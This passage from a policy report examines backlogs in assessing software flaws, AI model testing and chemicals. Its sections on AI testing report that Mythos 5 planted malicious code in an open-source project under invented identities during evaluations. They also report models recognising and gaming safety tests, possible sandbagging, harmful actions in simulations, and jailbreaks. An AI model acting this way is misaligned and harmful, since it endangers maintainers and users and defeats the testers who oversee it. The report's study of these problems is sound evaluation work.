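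Gamblin attributed almost all of the early overshoot to two organisations that had begun reporting far more flaws. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching explains most of the year's growth. In either case, the yearly count measures how hard people are looking and is a poor guide to how many flaws exist.

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites, illustrate the difference. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that the flaws became public in October 2026, but researchers at the security company Wiz found at least one of them in every version of PHP released in the previous ten years. The flaws were part of the threat surface for all that time. Finding them turned an unknown hazard into a known one, which defenders could repair and attackers could use, but it added no new hazard. A doubled count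 therefore means roughly twice as much work for the people who judge and repair flaws, not that software became twice as dangerous in a year.

Counts of the flaws that attackers use are closer to what matters, but they differ widely. VulnCheck estimates that attackers use a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%, which implies about 670 of the flaws from 2025 and 1,400 of those from 2026. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted only 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The two companies presumably see different attacks and apply different tests, and both miss attacks that nobody noticed. Both sets of figures show a rise, however. Google's imply a yearly pace about two-thirds higher in 2026 than in 2025. Its researchers attribute the increase mainly to faster attacks on flaws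 that already have patches, which makes slow installation of those patches a large part of the danger.

### NIST's backlog

NIST was closer to keeping up in 2025 than its backlog suggests. The nearly 42,000 flaws it processed that year came to 87% of the number added to the catalogue, but the same output would cover only about 42% of the flaws catalogued by mid-November 2026. (The comparison is rough, since some of the 42,000 may have been older entries.)

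In April 2026, NIST moved every backlogged flaw published before 1 March into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to request an analysis of a particular flaw, which it will carry out if it has the resources. This cleared the backlog without analyzing the flaws in it, so later backlog figures reflect NIST's policy as much as its capacity. The unanalyzed flaws are probably less dangerous than average, because NIST has always prioritized flaws that attackers are known to be using, and none of those were in the backlog. But attackers can start using an unanalyzed flaw at any time.

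Other organisations have taken over some of the scoring. CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reports that by May 2026 more than 500 could assign CVE numbers, and that the programme recognised 261 of them for adding details to their own entries. This adds capacity that NIST does not have to pay for, but it also means that a company often grades the flaws in its own products and may be tempted to grade them leniently. In September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the programme, published a framework for improving the quality of entries, which gHale (2026) describes in *Change on Horizon for CVE Program*.

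Numbering has kept up with the large number of reported flaws much better than NIST's analysis has. Hundreds of organisations share the numbering, while the analysis depended on one office. But assigning a number is also far easier than analysing a flaw, so the difference is only weak evidence that decentralised work keeps pace better.

### One catalogue or several

The CVE catalogue nearly stopped in April 2025. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme under contract to the US government, warned on 15 April that the contract would run out the next day. People would still have found flaws, but without shared numbers a researcher and a hospital could discuss the same flaw without realising it. CISA extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment.

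Some members of the programme's board responded by announcing a foundation that would make it independent of any single government. CIRCL, a computer-emergency centre in Luxembourg, launched a decentralised system called GCVE, in which participating organisations issue numbers without asking a central body for them. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May 2025. The scare made that database look more urgent, but a 2022 EU law already required it.

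The new catalogues work alongside the old one. For example, CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of November 24, 2025* (2025) lists a flaw under its CVE number and links to a GCVE record. Having several catalogues protects everyone if the US government cuts funding for CVE, but someone then has to match the entries that describe the same flaw.

The United States has so far responded to NIST's backlog with triage, and no body has gained the power to approve software in general. This is some evidence against the descriptive claim that a lag leads to central gatekeeping, but it is weak because only two and a half years have passed.

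### What Mythos Preview changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 partner organisations so they could repair important software before others had equally capable models. Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

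These numbers do not show how much of the gain came from the model. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates finding a weakness from exploiting it, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

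Epoch AI had no equally good benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at severe flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations. These disclosures were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and someone who spent as much on searching with older models might have found many of the same flaws.

The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this suspicion. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on its code, and Mythos Preview found just one more vulnerability, of low severity. Older tools had apparently found most of the vulnerabilities, at least in a program that people had already searched hard. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better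 than other models at finding flaws.

Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in discovery may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save human time. Later evidence casts some doubt on the improvement in judging severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Mythos Preview could still judge severity better than its predecessors, but maintainers can't rely on its ratings to decide what to fix first.

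If money and effort explain much of the surge in discovered vulnerabilities, a gatekeeper who withholds one model does little to slow discovery. Withholding Mythos Preview could do more to slow attacks, because its clear lead was in exploiting vulnerabilities.

### Too many reports for the maintainers

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Across all levels of severity, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 1,596 reports to 281 projects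 and 97 confirmed patches, or 6%.

The maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Others asked it to send findings straight away, without waiting for outside reviewers. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a severe flaw at two weeks, but such averages usually leave out flaws that are still unpatched, which makes repair look faster than it is.

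Businesses did much better with their own code, using another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because the businesses controlled the programs they were fixing, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on careful coordination between the person who finds a flaw and the maintainer.

In May, Anthropic could reasonably say it was too early to judge the open-source figures, because most reports were still within the 90-day period. By early September, it was no longer too early. Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which about 2,545 had reached maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Comparing these figures with May's gives a rough monthly rate for each step.

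| Step | By 22 May | By early September | Approximate monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 | 900 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,545 | 270 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 to 421 | 30 to 90 |

Each step ran at about a third of the speed of the one before, or less. Even if all 421 fixes and all 247 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates came from the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, more than 900 of those reports would still have gone unrepaired for over 90 days. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without announcing it, which would make the true number smaller, but only a great many unannounced fixes would close the gap. Anthropic has since said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

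### How fast attacks and patches arrive

A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it also alerts attackers. The two PHP flaws show how little time users can have to install a patch. PHP's developers released an emergency update on 21 October 2026. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's technology had helped to find the flaws and that governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day. Nearly 70% of websites needed the update, according to Krebs, and the internet company Cloudflare said it had already detected some exploitation of the flaws.

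But the time from disclosure to attack depends heavily on what counts as an attack. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that, during several days of confusion, two security companies announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims. Independent experts had worked out how to exploit the flaws by 25 October. CISA added them to its list of exploited flaws the next day, but its definition of "active exploitation" includes failed attempts. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that successful attacks were confirmed by 27 October. Depending on the definition, attackers took either less than a day or up to six days.

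Installation is harder to time because nobody has a complete list of the machines that need a patch. CISA gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to update PHP, although it was unclear how many federal systems used it. The deadline also doesn't show when administrators installed the update. Elsewhere in the government, installing it was still causing trouble almost four weeks after its release.

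### When the patch causes the outage

On 17 November the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network for classified communication began to fail. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems "to not come back up". The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). The agency staggered arrivals and closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening. A source quoted in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) confirmed Clayton's account but said that classified national security work continued.

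The episode shows that repairs can do harm even when no attacker is involved, but it is weaker evidence that haste was to blame. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance". An update that causes trouble four weeks after its release may not have been rushed. Old or unusual systems can fail after a patch no matter how carefully someone installs it.

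Several other large outages happened that month, but their reported causes don't show that the rush to patch was responsible for them all. Microsoft traced a worldwide failure of its email and office services partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, but it did not say whether the fix was related to security. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected.

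Still, every administrator has to choose between installing a patch at once and testing it first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unpatched office faces a 0.1% chance each day of an attack that would cost $10 million. Each day's delay then costs $10,000 in expected harm, or $100,000 for ten days of testing. If skipping the tests adds a 5% chance of a $1 million outage, the expected cost of skipping them is $50,000, so the office should install the patch immediately. But if the daily chance of attack is only 0.02%, ten days' delay costs $20,000 and testing first is cheaper. Good assessment therefore lowers the cost of repair, because administrators can use it to identify the patches that cannot wait.

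### The federal clearinghouse

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July (Executive Order 14409). It was meant to gather information about AI-related flaws and threats, which is now scattered among companies and agencies.

A shared record of flaws could save finders some wasted effort. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them, and expects such overlaps to become more common. If finders could check their discoveries against one confidential list, maintainers would receive fewer duplicate reports. Operators of power grids and banks might also get earlier warnings.

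But the order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the next year's budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report also warns that collecting sensitive details in federal systems would give attackers an attractive target. That risk is realistic, since a person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press in November that attackers had breached an unclassified CIA system.

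The clearinghouse would also do little to fix flaws directly, since its job is to share information and maintainers would still have to write the patches. Another part of the order told agencies to identify grants for research on using AI to detect flaws, which would put more money into discovery.

### Which capacity is short?

Searchers now find far more flaws than anyone can deal with, so finding them is no longer the main constraint, although searchers will never find every flaw and the PHP pair escaped notice for years. The largest backlog is in assessment, where about 23,400 of Anthropic's findings were waiting in September to be checked or recorded. Hiring enough reviewers to clear it would mostly move the backlog to the maintainers, who were fixing about a third of new reports at best. Repair is therefore the scarcest capacity in open-source software, and the attacks on flaws that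 already have patches suggest that installing patches is a serious bottleneck almost everywhere.

Better judgement about which flaws to repair first could still relieve much of the pressure. If VulnCheck is right that attackers use only 1.4% of flaws, a perfect forecast could cut 100,000 urgent repairs to 1,400. No forecast is perfect, and attackers would switch to other flaws if defenders repaired only the expected ones, but even a moderately good forecast would let maintainers spend their time where it does the most good.

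A gatekeeper that approved new software before release would add capacity to assess software and might prevent some future flaws. It could do nothing about most of the present backlog, which consists of flaws in programs people already use. A gatekeeper for AI models could delay attackers' access to the best tools while maintainers catch up. That delay would help only if maintainers repaired flaws faster than they did in the summer of 2026.

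## Is the testing of AI models falling behind the models?

Testers have tested dozens of AI models and their tools have improved, but what they can prove from the results is not keeping up with the models. Software maintainers can usually check whether a reported flaw is real by reading the code. Reading the parameters of a *frontier model*, an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, reveals much less about what the model will do, so testers have to run it and watch.

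### What testers do and what they need

Capability tests measure what a model can do when nothing restricts it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skill partly with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must break into through a long series of steps. In chemistry and biology, testers estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic uses one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones.

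Testers examine safeguards, such as a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, by attacking them. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), reports that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of weaknesses. These included new universal jailbreaks, tricks that unlock almost any answer a model is supposed to refuse.

Testers also study a model's own conduct, because a model with excellent safeguards against bad users could still do harm that no user asked for. They put the model in simulated situations where it could cheat, sabotage research or attack someone, and count how often it does.

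All of this requires access to the model before release, ideally including a version without safeguards, and enough time for the developer to act on the results. It also requires specialists in fields such as virology and hacking, tests that the model can't already pass easily, and many runs. If a model behaves well in all *n* runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, which would cost $3 million at a hypothetical $100 each. Even that rate can matter, since a model used a million times a day would fail 100 times a day.

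### An American centre and a British institute

The US government's main testing centre, a small division of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The table compares it with AISI, using Burke's report, Beaumont's review and the annual report of DSIT, the British science and technology department that AISI belongs to.

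| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Staff | "Tiny", with recent departures | More than 100 technical staff |
| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Director joined in 2025 |
| Publication | Stopped by August 2026 | Still publishing in December 2026 |

The American centre's budget is small. Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing alone were worth up to ten times as much. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre is meant to examine, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

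Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since run the centre as well.

The centre is also moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from the news site The Information, reports that the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre in about April. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to work under them. Some critics told Burke they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps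 money. A better-funded centre under political control might test more models but publish less about them. The centre may already be testing a lot in private, but while it publishes nothing, outsiders can't check its work or its independence.

AISI is also part of a government department, so it is not independent of ministers. Its advantage is that it publishes its methods and results, including embarrassing ones about its own tests, which lets other researchers challenge them.

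### Access that a developer can withdraw

Testers can do little with staff and money if they can't access the model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described generous cooperation with government testers, who had received models at several stages of development, versions the public never saw, and information about the company's safeguards and internal security. DSIT's annual report also mentions access agreements with the major developers.

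The agreements evidently did not guarantee access to every model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI. AISI could still test such models after release, but developers can change safeguards most easily before then.

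The interruption was at least partly temporary, because AISI tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. Nobody has publicly explained why Mythos 5.1 was different. A few weeks before Mythos 5.1 launched, AISI had reported serious misconduct by the previous model, Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, but a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has reason to worry about publishing bad news.

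Private auditors can face similar limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the testing organisation METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing. Reviewers working on these terms can find faults in a company's reasoning, but they can't check whether the model behaves as the company believes.

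### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is *saturated* when the best models do so well on it that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. The two cyber ranges of the AI Security Institute (AISI) were close to this point by May 2026. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that an updated Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both. It finished one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. If a later model succeeded every time, the ranges would register the improvement but not how far its abilities went beyond them. AISI has been building progressively harder cyber tests since 2023 for this reason.

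When models saturate a test, developers lose the simplest argument that a model is safe. While a model fails at the components of a dangerous task, its developer can argue that it could not do the whole task. Once it succeeds, the developer has to estimate how much it would help a real attacker, who may have money and training, and experts can easily disagree about that. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

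A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. It may succeed if testers let it use more computing power, and AISI warned in July 2026 that policymakers could underestimate cyber risks by relying on low-budget tests. It added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Models might also *sandbag*, or perform below their true ability during a test, and Beaumont describes AISI's work on detecting this as experimental. A capability test therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, while anyone deciding whether to approve it wants to know the maximum.

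Testing models also becomes more dangerous as they improve. In July 2026 AISI gave models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards, to copy the conditions of a real attacker. Ticong reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its work by 1 October. In the meantime it had tightened controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran. These precautions seem necessary, but limiting a model's access to the outside world makes a test less realistic,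 and may make it easier for the model to tell that it is being tested.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent models very often consider whether they are being tested. In AISI's tests before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model did so in 96% of runs. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and a sensible model might also consider it in an odd but real situation. Still, few of the runs can have shown how the model acts when it does not consider whether it is being tested.

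Other evidence suggests that models' suspicion that they are being tested is spreading and affects what they do. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. Anthropic has looked for this awareness in its models' internal workings as well as in what they write, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results. In 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives about 29% for Mythos Preview, but that is the share of transcripts in which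 the model privately considered that it might be in a test. None of these figures is comparable with AISI's 96%.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines a good result. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 25% of the rest. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 1% of all runs. They would see the same 1% if the model misbehaved at that rate whether or not it suspected a test. To tell the two cases apart, testers have to know how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing on this for Mythos 5.2.

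*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. For instance, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of hacking skill might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

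*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that seems to contradict this. In one task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. But the added sentence also hinted at what the test measured, so it may have worked for the reason Hsu and Arnesen found. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that a newer model can react to a cue its predecessor mostly ignored, so test awareness measured in one model may be a poor guide to its successor.

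Testers learn about many of these suspicions from the reasoning that models write out as they work, but this reasoning may reveal fewer of them as models become able to do more without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competitor in school mathematics about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the equivalent was six minutes at most.

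### Better conduct, with two possible explanations

There is evidence that testing is keeping up. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Governments, companies and universities around the world use its free testing software, so new testers no longer have to start from scratch. AISI's researchers have also built a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself, and they helped developers fix weaknesses in their safeguards before criminals found them.

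The models' conduct in tests has also improved. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, although Anthropic cautions that these rates do not predict real-world behaviour. An earlier AISI study found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But every model AISI tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to, and AISI could not rule out that this ability had affected the result.

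XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both may have contributed, and the published rates alone are not enough to determine how much each did.

Bad conduct in a test is easier to interpret than good conduct, though not always easy. A model that attacks someone in a simulation may have believed that the victim was imaginary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, with invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend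 treating misconduct in tests as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that tests may overstate how often models misbehave at work. Even so, a developer needs to fix a model that attacks people in a test, whereas a clean result may only mean that the model recognised the test. A gatekeeper who relied on these tests would therefore have better grounds for refusing models than for approving them.

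### What 272 experts expected

 

When tests leave so many questions unanswered, people turn to expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' anonymous ratings and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

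The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and under "pragmatic mitigations" they make sensible, cost-effective efforts.

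Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. They expected every risk to be less severe with mitigation. Their average estimate for the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, for instance, fell from 21.5% to 12%. But they still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance. If the risks were independent, this would imply at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years (1 − 0.95²⁴). The study warns against combining its estimates this way, because it did not ask about the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

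These numbers show that many specialists are worried, but they are weak evidence that assessment or repair lacks capacity. The experts never rated how well particular mitigations work. The description of the second scenario was deliberately brief, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary audits and another a licensing system. A remaining risk of 5% could mean that testers can't keep up, or that they understand a danger well but removing it is too expensive. For example, the experts still put the remaining chance of catastrophic environmental harm from AI at 12%, and more testing of models would do little to reduce it.

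The estimates may also be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and some had nominated themselves. Domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The participants answered before the 2026 models appeared, so their estimates could now be too high or too low for that reason as well.

### Money, access or science?

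The shortage of money is the easiest to fix. Raising the American centre's budget to the British level would cost about $70 million a year and would pay for harder capability tests, more computing power and thousands more runs. The extra money would do less for the centre's leadership and independence, which depend on political decisions.

A lack of access can limit testing more than a lack of money for as long as it lasts, as AISI found in September 2026, because testers can't test a model they can't reach, whatever their budget. A law could require developers to give testers access.

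The biggest limit on testing is scientific. Even with unlimited money and full access to a model, testers could not be confident that good behaviour in a test would continue outside it. Access to records of how people use the models might help. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use because they worked with OpenAI's data, which outside testers generally lack. Records of accidents are also scarce. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it reviewed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Without such records, testers can't learn which of their tests would have predicted the failures. A central gatekeeper could demand these records from developers, but a law could give several independent testers the same right.

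## What happened when earlier technologies outran their assessors?

People began using chemicals, medicines, atomic energy and genetic engineering before anyone had fully assessed their hazards. The United States responded to each differently, so their histories can help test the descriptive claim that a lag in assessment leads to central gatekeeping. If the claim is right, the fields with the worst lags should have acquired the strongest gatekeepers.

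### A right to object to new chemicals

Chemicals have the largest assessment lag of the four technologies. Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, argue that companies produce and release synthetic chemicals, plastics and other new materials faster than the world can assess or monitor them. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, report that more than 350,000 chemicals are registered worldwide for production and use. Regulators mostly examine these one at a time, often only after evidence of harm appears.

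Persson and colleagues also conclude that humanity has left the "safe operating space" in which the Earth's systems stay stable. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities”*, objects that they have found a limit on how fast society can screen chemicals, not a limit of the planet. *Response to Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space”* (2022) concedes that nobody has put a number on the planetary limit. Both sides agree that assessment is far behind.

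Congress passed the main American law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, in 1976 after about five years of debate and several scandals, including the poisoning of workers at a pesticide factory in Hopewell, Virginia. The act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) review new chemicals. The roughly 62,000 substances already in use could stay on the market unless EPA showed that they posed an unreasonable risk, which it rarely did. EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later.

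A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA and wait 90 days. It could then start production unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Under a rule like this, delay favours the product, because a chemical reaches the market even if nobody finishes examining it. EPA could object to a product, but companies did not need its approval, so it was not yet a full gatekeeper.

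### The reform of 2016 and its queue

In 2016 Congress reversed the rule, and a company now cannot make a new chemical until EPA has formally determined its risk. GAO reports that a congressional committee had been concerned about the pace of EPA's work and its ability to use the powers it had. This is the clearest case in the four histories of a lag leading to a gatekeeper. But the change took forty years, and other factors contributed. Several states had begun to restrict chemicals themselves, and chemical companies supported the reform partly because they preferred a single national standard.

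EPA has struggled with its new role. Of the reviews it completed between 2017 and 2022, it typically finished fewer than 10% within 90 days. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. At that rate, EPA would need about 18 years to clear it. The American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group, counted only full notices for new chemicals and found 446 under review in January, 307 of which had waited a year or more.

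The companies are not inventing chemicals any faster. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that EPA received 2,623 notices of new chemicals between the reform and November 2024, or roughly 310 a year, but only 192 in fiscal year 2024. EPA also received 242 exemption requests that year, mostly for chemicals made in small volumes, and is supposed to decide such requests within 30 days. At those rates, an agency that met its deadlines would have about 70 submissions pending at any time, not 571. EPA officials told GAO that having to make a formal determination on every chemical had added greatly to their work. In responding to the earlier lag, Congress created a new one that keeps chemicals off the market instead of letting them through unexamined.

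Delaying new chemicals does not always protect people. Six of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed said that delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. EPA has never evaluated most existing chemicals, so a factory may keep using a toxic solvent while a safer replacement awaits review.

EPA's list of chemicals contained 86,631 entries in February 2022, of which 42,039 were in active use. If EPA completed 20 full evaluations every three years, roughly the reform's minimum pace, it would need more than 6,000 years to evaluate the active ones. Most of them presumably don't need a full evaluation, and toxicologists can often predict a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. But Kunnas's proposed remedy is still drastic, because he wants a moratorium on new chemicals until assessors have cleared the backlog. The moratorium would last for generations unless assessors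 could use such shortcuts for nearly all the chemicals.

Regulators are also slow to act on risks they have already identified. EPA finished evaluating the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020 and found that it posed an unreasonable risk. The law gave EPA two years from then to issue a final rule, but it had still not issued one by June 2026.

EPA blames delays in its chemical reviews on a shortage of staff and money. In a 2025 report, GAO put more of the blame on management, according to *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025). Both could be right. Manufacturers' fees pay for some of the reviews, and EPA's authority to collect them would have expired on 30 September 2026 if Congress had not extended it that month, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026).

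### Making manufacturers produce the data

The European Union divided the work differently in REACH, a regulation it adopted in 2006. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year, whether old or new, must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data at their own expense. In principle, assessment capacity should grow with the number of chemicals, because each company that adds to the work must also do some of it. The European Environment Agency counted over 26,600 registered chemicals by December 2020.

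Many of the registrations are poor. *How dangerous chemicals are very often we don’t know that*, an article from the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, reports that two German agencies reviewed 6,000 files on the most commonly used chemicals and found information missing for 69% of the substances. A company has little reason to pay for an expensive test that might ruin its product, so somebody still has to check the files. The bottleneck has therefore moved from producing data to checking and acting on it. In *The Need for Speed*, a report for an environmental campaign group, Santos, Buonsante and colleagues (2022) complain that the EU takes a decade to control a harmful chemical.

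However, production and imports of trichloroethylene and five phthalates (common plastic softeners) fell by more than 90% in roughly a decade. REACH probably caused part of the decline, though manufacturers may also have been responding to customers or to other laws.

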